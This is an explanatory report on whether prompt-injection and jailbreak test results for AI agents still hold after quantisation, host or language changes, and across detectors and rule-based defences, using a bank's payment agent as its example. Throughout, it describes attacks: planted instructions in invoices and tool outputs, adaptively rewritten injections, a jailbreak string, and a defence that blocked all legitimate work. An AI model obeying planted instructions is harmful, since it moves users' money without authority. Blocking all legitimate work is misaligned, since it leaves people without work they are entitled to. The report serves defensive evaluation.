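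Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the original weights, and on average these had almost no effect, so the changes came from the exact pattern of rounding. Of two copies of Qwen2.5-3B made with different software, both using five bits per weight including overheads, only one continued harmful answers more often than the original. The description "We run the 4-bit version" is therefore too vague for a security claim.

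Using an 8-bit copy did not significantly change any model's overall rate, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. Drift of 10% in individual verdicts can therefore mean that as many answers got better as got worse.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts of each kind. INT8 and INT4 are 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and AWQ is a method meant to protect the most important weights.

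| | Original | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Followed ordinary instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

With 300 prompts, only the 11-point rise in deception is clearly too large to be due to chance. The INT4 model followed ordinary instructions almost as well as the original, so a bank that checked only whether its agent still worked would not have noticed a problem.

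A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was judged to fulfill 77.6% of harmful requests in INT4, compared with 56.7% originally. The judge may have counted some repetitive nonsense as compliance, since such nonsense made up 42% of the INT4 answers, up from 3%.

Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for a string of text that would jailbreak the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B but not the original. On 426 new requests, adding the string raised the copy's compliance from 44.1% to 46.2% and lowered the original's from 35.9% to 32.6%. The effect is small, but a tester who tried the string only on the original would have concluded that it made the model safer.

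### A different host or region

Several companies may offer a model under the same name, and each decides how to run it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not. If the vendor tested on Azure and the bank buys directly from OpenAI, the bank loses a filter that was present in the test. If the vendor tested on OpenAI's service and the bank uses Azure, the bank's results might be better than the vendor's. A new region needs the same checks if its versions, filters or hardware differ.

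Results can also depend on the customer's account. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 801 trials of coding agents using Fable 5, and the fallback model gave at least one of the replies in 27.6% of them, compared with the 20.9% Anthropic had reported for the same benchmark. Accounts authorised for security work got more permissive treatment. The vendor may have tested through such an account, so the bank should retest through its own.

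A host can also change the service after the bank has tested it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers by sending each the letter "x" every hour. They recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer and looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The average was 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, a service would have about a 58% chance of changing within a year of its test. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI.

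No provider confirmed what had happened, and some of the shifts may have come from harmless changes in hardware or software. The monitoring shows that a service changed, but finding out whether it became less secure requires a new round of attacks.

### Another language

A model that refuses a request in English may comply with the same request in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

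*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that an international network of government AI safety and security institutes ran in early 2025. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model judged the answers, human reviewers then checked them in each language, and the human verdict counted where the two disagreed.

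On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of the English score. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, the category closest to the bank's problem. When Japan's institute ran its own test of these attacks, they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Overall results in French and English differed by only about one point, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on these attacks.

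The judge also worked less well in some languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers. In one set of 400 answers, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable and the judge missed 40 of them.

These figures come from tests of older models, with a single run per language and few reviewers. The testers also put the system's instructions and the attack in the same message, which a well-built agent would not do. The network published a joint test of agents in July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later one.

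Translating the old attacks may not be enough, because attackers can also mix languages or write one language in another's script. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists both among the known methods.

### Knowing that the tested system is still running

A model name doesn't specify most of the configuration, and some names are aliases that providers move to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. The usual remedy is to pin a version, for example by requesting "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" instead of "gpt-4o" (*LLM Code Smells*, 2026). Pinning prevents most unplanned upgrades, but the host can still change the filters or serving software, and providers eventually retire dated versions.

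The bank also needs to know which version the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found none that let an outsider match a running service to its published safety test. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could request, but some of the figures it reported were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

A content hash, a short code computed from a file, gives stronger evidence that the file is unchanged, because any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available. If the vendor's report included the hash, the bank could request exactly the same files. The bank would still have to trust the host to run them, and the hash would not cover a filter that runs elsewhere.

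To know that the tested system is still running, the bank needs:

- the pinned version in the test report, and the version that produced each reply
- a hash of the weights, or at least their precision and the software that quantised them
- version numbers for the host's filters, hidden instructions and routing rules
- its own hashes of its prompts, tool definitions and harness code
- notice before any of these change, with enough time to test the old and new systems side by side

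Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose every change to such components, even when nobody has measured its effect. Larger changes in behaviour would require new documentation or a full re-evaluation. Until providers do this, the bank can ask for it in its contract. It should also get written permission to retest, because six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

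Monitoring can detect unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices and can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace return the probabilities it needs. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 test cases where a different model was substituted, with no false alarms in 16 controls. A quantised copy of the right model is harder to detect, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that fingerprinting methods can miss it.

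The table lists the minimum retest for each change. The bank should run all of these retests in its own harness and set an equivalence margin in advance.

| Change | Part of the claim it threatens | Smallest retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Configuration and date; the old attacks may also miss new weaknesses | Run the saved attacks on both versions, then let the same adaptive attacker search for new attacks on each |
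| Fine-tuning | Configuration, especially refusals and resistance to planted instructions | Compare the model before and after training on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections; repeat after each training run |
| Quantisation | Configuration, specifically the exact weights | Run the same attacks on the original and the exact copy in use, check that the answers make sense, and develop some attacks against the copy |
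| New host, region or account | Configuration, especially filters, precision and fallback models | Compare the settings, then run the saved attacks through the bank's own account and record which model answers |
| New language | Threat model and judge | Have fluent speakers adapt the most damaging attacks, include mixed-language versions, and read a sample of the supposed failures |
| Unexplained alarm from monitoring | Date, and possibly configuration | Rerun the saved attacks and ask the host what changed; without an answer, treat the service as a new version |

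## Which protections carry over: filters, model behaviour and enforced rules

If the bank copies the vendor's protections as well as its model, how much of the vendor's result still applies depends on what stopped the 300 attempts. A detector may have removed the planted instructions before the model read them. The model may have read them and ignored them. Or the model may have tried to follow them, and ordinary program code blocked the email. The success rate is zero in all three cases, but each protection depends on different conditions staying the same.

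| Protection | What has to remain true in the bank's agent | A change that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that screens text | The bank's documents, and the attacks hidden in them, resemble text on which the detector works | Invoices arrive as database records instead of emails |
| Model trained or instructed to resist | The model still recognises and ignores planted instructions in the new task and harness | A new model version, or a harness that drops the label on untrusted text |
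| Rule enforced by program code | Every route to the harmful action passes through the rule, and the records it checks are true | A new tool that moves money without triggering the rule |

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) calls a constraint "prompt-only" if the program states it to the model and never verifies it, "code-checked" if the program tests for violations, and "capability-bound" if the system lacks the means to violate it. The vendor's assistant has never made an unauthorised payment because it has no payment tool. This protection is capability-bound, the strongest of the three, and the bank loses it on the first day because its own deployment gives the assistant a payment tool.

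### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Detectors are the easiest protection to install because they require no change to the model or agent. Buyers often choose one by its benchmark score. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) checked whether those scores predict how well a detector screens the text an agent's tools return.

AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues used, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attacks, which produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated emails, calendars and records and ran the same calls again. Any output that differed from its clean version contained an injection. Searching for the attack text would have missed some injections, because AgentDojo breaks long text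 across lines.

The main AgentDojo comparison used 585 harmless outputs and 432 injected ones. Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. There, Liu hid the attacks in product names, where a marketplace seller could put them. The third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and coding answers with attacks inserted.

A detector scores each text, and the deployer sets the threshold above which to block it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text. Liu therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless text in a test set, then counted the injections it caught. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors, and its last two columns give false alarms at the default threshold.

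| Detector | BIPIA: injections caught | AgentDojo: injections caught | τ-bench: injections caught | AgentDojo: false alarms | τ-bench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
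| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

A buyer who chose a detector by its BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every injection on AgentDojo. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 between detection on BIPIA and on AgentDojo. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28, so about 64% of pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. With only fifteen detectors, the 0.28 could be due to chance, but the true correlation could also be higher.

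Rankings by false-alarm rate transferred better, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. False alarms are disruptive because one flagged output can stop a whole task. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to the message "Password updated", and at its default threshold it would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. The rates transferred less reliably than the rankings, and Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%. The bank could use published false-alarm results to draw up a shortlist, but it would have to measure the rate on its own invoices.

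### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers publish its training data, so Liu searched it for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half. The 95.1% comes only from test-half attacks, so PIGuard had not memorised them, but it had been trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same way.

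PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu hid in τ-bench's product names, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the nine that were not in its training data. Nine attacks is a small sample, but the results give no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard catch it inside other text.

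Horizon-Labs had the best results on both agent benchmarks. Its developers release the script that assembles its training data. Liu checked the five sources most likely to contain attacks from the three test sets and found none of those attacks, though the sources do contain other injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that are similar in form to its training inputs.

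That explanation fits the results, but Liu could audit only two of the fifteen detectors, and the search finds only exact copies. A more direct test would train two copies of the same detector on the same attacks, one with the attacks as bare prompts and the other with them inside tool outputs.

A detector's accuracy can also depend on how its input is labelled. Sheltron accepts a label for where a text came from. When Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs "other" instead of "tool_result", false alarms rose from 4.4% to 85.6%. An engineer at the bank could make a good detector unusable by leaving this label at the wrong value.

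Liu's attacks were fixed, so an attacker who adapts to the detector would do better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that repeatedly rewrote injections, using only how often each one worked as feedback. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

### The same pattern in other tests

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) looks mainly at harmless text that resembles an attack. The best detector reached an F1 score above 0.98 on data like its training data. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The same detector blocked 31% of harmless prompts on topics such as security and system instructions. Shire and Kim took these prompts from public collections and chose them to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer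 false alarms.

They then tried a standard remedy, adding 419 harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data. The false alarm rate on other prompts written in the same style fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the prompts from public collections it barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. This supports Liu's explanation more strongly than the audit does, because the researchers changed only the training data.

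A change of subject could make a detector miss more attacks or block more harmless inputs. One detector caught over 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 43.5% in text about programming. In legal text it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless inputs, although that figure varied a lot between training runs. Liu's finding about false alarms therefore seems to hold between two sets of tool outputs, but it shouldn't be extended to different kinds of text.

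*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that the best detector changed with the test set. When harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, a simple model based on word frequencies had the highest overall score, ahead of much larger neural networks. On a broader mix of harmful and ordinary requests, it fell well behind them. The researchers trained their detectors on only 694 prompts, and some results varied widely depending on which prompts they used, so the exact rankings matter less than the change between test sets.

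The ProtectAI v2 classifier appears in all three studies. Shire and Kim found that it caught 86% of attacks at its default threshold. Liu found that it caught 0.5% on AgentDojo with false alarms held to 1%. Akinrele and Gowda tested it as part of a product called LLM Guard. With the same 1% limit, it caught none of the attacks in the set with misleading harmless prompts. On a more conventional set, it beat the researchers' own leading models at both the 1% and 5% limits. A vendor could truthfully quote the 86%, but the bank would learn almost nothing from it about how the classifier would perform on invoices.

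Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. A bank that processes 10,000 harmless documents a month would have to deal with about 100 false alarms. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in 1,000 is an attack, only 7% of their best detector's alarms would be real. Staff who find that 93 alarms in 100 are false will probably start approving flagged inputs without checking them.

### When the model resists by itself

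A model's own resistance to prompt injection can depend on its task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on parts of AgentDojo with no defence. No attack succeeded in the office tasks, many of which involve reading and summarising. In one, the model read a planted instruction to email out a security code but only answered the user's question about appointments. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time in banking, where the user's own tasks involved sending money, and 58.3% of the time in a workplace chat, where they involved sending messages.

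The researchers suggest that an injected action succeeds more easily when the agent is already taking actions. The comparison is imperfect because the model could carry out only three of the six attack goals in the office tasks even when asked directly. Still, the bank is moving from an assistant that mostly handles text to one that pays people, so a zero result for the first assistant is poor evidence about the second.

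### Two defences with the same zero

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared rules in program code with instructions given to the model. The test agent used DeepSeek's chat model and could transfer money, send emails, delete files and post comments. Yin wrote 30 attack scenarios, each with 12 versions of the planted text, and 20 harmless scenarios.

The first pair of defences was a system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content, and a filter for words such as "transfer" and "delete". The second pair was a gate that refused high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded a confirmation, and a check that limited recipients and other details to permitted values. Yin also tested each defence alone. The last column gives the results when an attacker rewrote each blocked attack and tried again.

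| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Success after adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| System prompt | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0% after seven rounds |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 20 of 20 | 83.3% after seven rounds |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 20 of 20 | 0% after seven rounds |
| Check on details | 6.7% | 20 of 20 | 30.0% after seven rounds |
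| System prompt and filter | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0% after three rounds |
| Gate and check | 0% | 20 of 20 | 0% after three rounds |

Both pairs stopped every attack, but the first also stopped every legitimate action. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents, calls a run "conformant" if it breaks no rule and "useful" if it achieves the intended result, so an agent that does nothing can be conformant without being useful.

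The two defences also reached zero for different reasons. With the gate in place, the model requested the attacker's action in 83.3% of cases by the seventh round, and the gate blocked every request. With only the system prompt, the model requested it in 36.7% of cases, but nothing harmful went through. Similar requests in the earlier tests usually lacked details such as the recipient. Yin tried and failed to break the system prompt defence, but expects a stronger attack to succeed. Each seven-round result covers only 30 cases, so a true attack success rate of up to 9.5% remains possible for both defences.

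Yin repeated the basic test on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Again, no attacks succeeded against either pair, and the model completed no tasks with the first. But with the first pair in place, Llama requested the attacker's action in 1.4% of attacks, compared with 23.3% for DeepSeek. This difference gives some support to Yin's view that the first pair's success in stopping every attack depends on the model, although that result did carry over to Llama.

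A clearer difference appeared on AgentDojo's banking tasks, again with DeepSeek. Out of 576 cases for each setup, 25 attacks succeeded with no defence, 11 with the first pair and 3 with the second. Chance could just about explain the gap between 11 and 3, and AgentDojo's automatic checks missed 11 other attacks during the study, enough to matter with counts this small. The ranking on legitimate work was also reversed, with the agent completing 87.7% of its tasks with the first pair and 79.7% with the second. So the most striking result in Yin's own test, that the system prompt blocked all legitimate work, did not carry over to AgentDojo.

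Nor did the second pair's advantage extend to everything. In AgentDojo's travel, office and chat tasks, it made no significant difference to attack success.

Yin explains the results with a scale that sorts 22 defences by what their decisions rest on, from what the model itself says to restrictions that can be proved. Yin devised the scale, wrote the scenarios, built the defences and chose the pairs. No other person rated the defences, and the evidence that others would classify them the same way comes from language models of a single family, two of which agreed on 20 of the 22. It is still worth asking any vendor the questions behind the scale, namely what stopped the attack and whether the attacker could have influenced it.

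### What an enforced rule guarantees

Engineers have a method for stating what a component will do and what it needs from its surroundings. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a contract has an assumption *A* about the surroundings and a guarantee *G* about the component's behaviour when *A* holds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply this to agents' tool calls. A component with possible behaviours *M* satisfies the contract if

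*M* ⊆ *G* ∪ not-*A*.

Every possible behaviour must either meet the guarantee or occur when the assumption is false. If the assumption fails, the contract promises nothing.

For the bank's payment rule, the contract could be:

- **Assumption 1:** Only the confirmation service can write confirmation records, and it does so only after an authorised employee approves a specific payee, account and amount.
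- **Assumption 2:** The agent can move money only through the payment tool, and the rule runs every time the agent calls that tool.
- **Guarantee:** Every payment matches an earlier, unused confirmation with the same payee, account and amount.

Suppose a forged invoice leads the agent to try to pay £48,000 into a new account. When the agent calls the payment tool, the rule checks for a confirmation with those details, finds none and blocks the payment. The result would be the same with any model, in any language and however good the forgery was, because the check doesn't use the invoice.

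If the vendor shows that its code delivers the guarantee whenever the assumptions hold, the bank can reuse that work and check the assumptions in its own systems. It does not need to remeasure the attack success rate for this property each time the model changes. The bank can also give the confirmation service its own contract, which would guarantee the first assumption.

Xiao and colleagues' checker follows the sequence of tool calls and reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, so an operator can tell whether the agent or its environment needs fixing. It can detect only failures that show up in the data it receives.

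Some rules are also easier to enforce than others. The checker can enforce "No payment before confirmation" by blocking the payment, because the violation is obvious at that moment. It can't enforce "Tell the supplier after every payment" this way because the message could still come later, so it leaves the rule open and records a failure if the session ends without the message.

### How the payment rule can fail

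A forged confirmation defeats the rule even if the rule's code is correct. Yin cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues on a similar gate, where no attacks succeeded when the records were genuine, but 8.8% did when 10% of confirmations were forged. The bank would have this problem if its agent could write to the confirmation database, or if the harness created a record whenever an email contained "approved by finance".

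The rule also can't stop an action it doesn't cover. All three successful attacks on Yin's second pair in AgentDojo's banking tasks were password changes. The code checked recipients, and a password change has none, so the requests passed. A rule that works with the vendor's tools can also fail at the bank if the field names differ. Yin found that the code looked for fields with names such as "recipient" or "email", but the fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the recipient check never ran on emails.

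At the bank, the dangerous omission might be a tool that edits suppliers' saved account details. Blocking every high-risk call that the rule can't interpret would close such gaps, but when Yin tried this on AgentDojo's travel tasks, the share completed fell from 76.4% with no defence to 54.6%.

Finally, an attacker can do harm through actions the rule permits. An employee may approve the forged invoice, perhaps because the agent reported that it matches the purchase order. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions don't stop misleading text, and that people who receive many approval requests grow tired and stop reading them. A list of permitted accounts also has limits. In one AgentDojo task, a legitimate payment goes to a new landlord whose account number is the attacker's in other cases. Yin's list blocked the payment, and adding the account would have let the attacks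 through.

How the bank words its tasks affects this risk. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the document decide the action ("do what this email asks") than when the user named it. "Pay this invoice" names the action, but the agent still takes the account and amount from a document the attacker may have written. If the employee picks the supplier from a verified list and types the amount, the rule can check the agent's request against details that didn't come from the document.

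### An adaptive attack on a defence outside the model

Progent is a defence that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Narisetty and colleagues attacked it in the same three AgentDojo settings, using eight user tasks from each, and repeated the whole test three times. By default, a language model writes Progent's policy and can widen it during a task, so they targeted that model with an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step.

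| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up, whereas most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested failed. The rise in banking was about one extra successful attack per run. Ma and colleagues' automated search similarly raised attack success against four of the five defences that had best resisted fixed attacks, the exception being Progent.

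The result is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack on a small model, and they suspect that its gentle wording made the agent less likely to obey. The three runs repeated the same tasks, so their close agreement is little evidence that the result would hold for other tasks. The researchers also work for a company that builds its security tools on this approach. With the protection in place, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls for each.

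The tests did not include an attack that uses only tools the policy already allows. For the bank, this omits the most obvious fraud, which is changing the account number on a genuine payment. Progent checks the tool's name and the values the agent passes to it, but does not track where those values came from.

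## Designing and running a transfer test

Nobody has tested the bank's payment agent, so the bank has to run a transfer test, which checks whether a security claim also holds in the target deployment. It has eight steps:

1. Restate the claim for the target.
2. List the differences between source and target.
3. Predict which differences matter.
4. Fix the pass mark.
5. Run the attacks on a known-good and a known-vulnerable system.
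6. Attack the target, using its own inputs and tools.
7. Let an adaptive attacker try.
8. Accept, restrict or reject the claim.

The bank should finish the first four steps before it looks at any results. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the claim or the pass mark until its agent passes.

### Restating the claim

The vendor claimed that its email assistant resisted 300 prompt-injection attempts. The bank's version has to describe the bank's own system and the loss it is worried about:

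> When the payment agent handles emails, invoices and supplier websites, an outsider who knows its safeguards but can't log in to the bank's systems causes an unauthorised payment in less than 2% of attempts.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) compares the conditions of a security test to the roads and weather in which developers test a self-driving car. The developers need more evidence before they can extend the result to other roads or weather.

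The bank also has to decide which payments count as unauthorised. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful rule based on who wrote the text the agent read. A bystander, such as the sender of an unrelated email, has no legitimate say in a payment, so any attempt to change it is an attack. A supplier has some say, because its invoice states what the bank owes. The paper therefore treats an inflated invoice as ordinary data manipulation, but it counts an invoice claiming that the finance department has already approved the payment as an injection, because a supplier can't grant approval.

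The bank loses the same money whether a prompt injection or an inflated invoice causes the bad payment, so it should count both as failures. It should record them separately because they need different fixes. A model that resists injections better won't catch an inflated invoice, but a check against the purchase order might.

### Listing the differences and predicting which matter

The bank can use the five parts of a security claim as a checklist for comparing the two deployments, but it needs a more detailed list for attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes nine dimensions on which prompt injections differ, and warns that passing a benchmark that tests some of them doesn't establish coverage of the rest. The StepJack benchmark, for example, splits an attack across several pieces of content, and the attack works only when the agent processes them together. The bank's agent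 would read an invoice, an email thread and a supplier's website before making one payment, so an attacker would have more places to put those pieces than with an assistant that summarises single emails.

The full list of differences will probably be too long to test item by item. For each one, the bank should write down whether it expects more successful attacks, fewer, or no change, and why.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested how well such predictions work. They gave 13 models the AgentDojo tasks and put the same attack text in either a tool's output or its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. The gap was much smaller for most models. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of the two rates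 by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4.

The researchers then used results from three of AgentDojo's four settings to predict which place would be riskier for each model in the fourth. They were right in 40 of 52 cases. This is a good way to decide where to spend most of a testing budget, but testing only the predicted place would have missed the riskier one in the other 12 cases.

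The bank could run a small pilot of this kind, sending the same attack texts through emails, invoices, websites and tool descriptions. After the main test, it can compare its written predictions with the results. If the bank predicted that French invoices would make no difference and they do, its explanation of why the vendor's result should carry over is probably wrong, and it should reconsider anything else that depends on that explanation.

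### Reweighting the source results

Sometimes the only relevant difference is how often each type of input occurs. The tester can then calculate a new overall rate without running more attacks:

target success rate = sum over input types of (success rate given that type × the target's share of that type)

Suppose attacks in the source test succeeded 1% of the time through web pages and 5% through email. If 90% of the attacks come through web pages and 10% through email, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. In a target deployment where the mix is 20% web and 80% email, the rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5%, or 4.2%.

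Reweighting works only if each type of attack succeeds as often in the target as it did in the source. Medical researchers have the same problem when they apply a trial's results to a new group of patients. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) explains that reweighting can partly correct for a different mix of patients, but not for a change in how similar patients respond, for example because their other care has improved. If the bank's harness makes email attacks more effective, the 5% is wrong for the bank, and reweighting can't correct it.

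The source test must also have included every type of input that the target receives. The vendor never tested invoices, so the bank has no invoice rate to put into the formula. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, recommends reporting the original result separately when this overlap is missing or the weights are unstable.

Reweighting makes an estimate less precise when most of the weight falls on a small part of the source test. Suppose the 1% success rate came from 900 web attacks and the 5% rate from only 100 email attacks. The overall rate of 1.4% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. After reweighting to 80% email, the estimate of 4.2% has a margin of about 3.4 points, because it depends almost entirely on five successful email attacks.

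Finally, calculating the weighted average requires knowing the target's shares. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution for future inputs doesn't make the inputs follow it. With attacks, the shares depend on the attackers. An attacker who learns that email works best will use only email and will succeed 5% of the time, whatever the mix in the bank's ordinary traffic. The bank can use the weighted average to estimate losses from indiscriminate scams, but it should base its security claim on the rate for the weakest channel. Even 5% may be too low, since an attacker can also choose the most effective kind of email.

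### Fixing the pass mark

The bank decides that the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate must be below 2%. It expects about 50 serious attempts a year, with around £48,000 at stake in each, so a 2% success rate would mean one loss a year on average. If attackers reuse a successful attack, the average could be much higher, which is one reason for the separate adaptive test.

The bank has the budget for 300 attempts. The upper bound then stays below 2% only if at most one attempt succeeds. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the bank's limit, would fail this test about 44% of the time. With 600 attempts, the test would allow up to six successes, and the same agent would pass about 97% of the time. The bank goes ahead with 300, knowing that an agent within its limit may fail by chance.

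It also requires the agent to complete at least 95% of a set of genuine payments, since an agent that pays nobody would pass any attack test. The other condition is that no adaptive attacker causes losses above £5,000 in a day.

### Running the controls

Before attacking its real configuration, the bank runs the attacks on two altered copies. The known-vulnerable copy, which is the positive control, runs with its safeguards switched off and with an added instruction to treat notes on invoices as orders from the finance department. The bank also uses this copy to check whether the test software is delivering the attacks.

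The known-good copy has a payment tool that rejects every request. No payment can go through, so any success the judge reports is a false alarm. The judge may be counting payments that the agent only requested, or counting the agent's claims to have paid.

The known-good copy checks only the judge. It doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed against an acceptably secure agent that can make payments.

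### Attacking the target through its own inputs and tools

*MetaPI* turns a set of ordinary tasks into an injection test, and the bank could use the same method. The method starts with a record of the agent completing a task correctly, such as paying an invoice. A language model identifies the actions that changed something and the documents those actions were based on. It then looks for text in those documents that an outsider could have written, such as a free-text note on the invoice, and leaves out records that only the bank can edit.

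For each such place, the model generates goals for an attacker. Some goals redirect an action the agent would take anyway, such as by changing who gets paid. Others add an action, such as emailing a password to the attacker. An automated search then looks for wording that works, and the final version of each attack runs in the original environment. Where possible, Wang and colleagues score success by checking the details of the tool call, which for the bank would be the payee, account and amount.

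The researchers applied this to three existing benchmarks, covering personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. No defence they tested consistently provided strong security while allowing useful work.

### Whether measurements before release predict behaviour in use

A test with realistic tasks can still lead to the wrong conclusion about live use. Kaur borrows a condition from medicine, where a substitute measurement, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks, supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population.

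OpenAI has checked some of its own pre-release measurements against real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes the method. The company takes real conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model checks the new replies for undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use. OpenAI uses the rate of each behaviour as its forecast for the new model. After release, the same grading model checks real conversations, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

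The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.4 and applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that the GPT-5.4 predictions reflect a change made to the method after the model's release, but that the team fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates.

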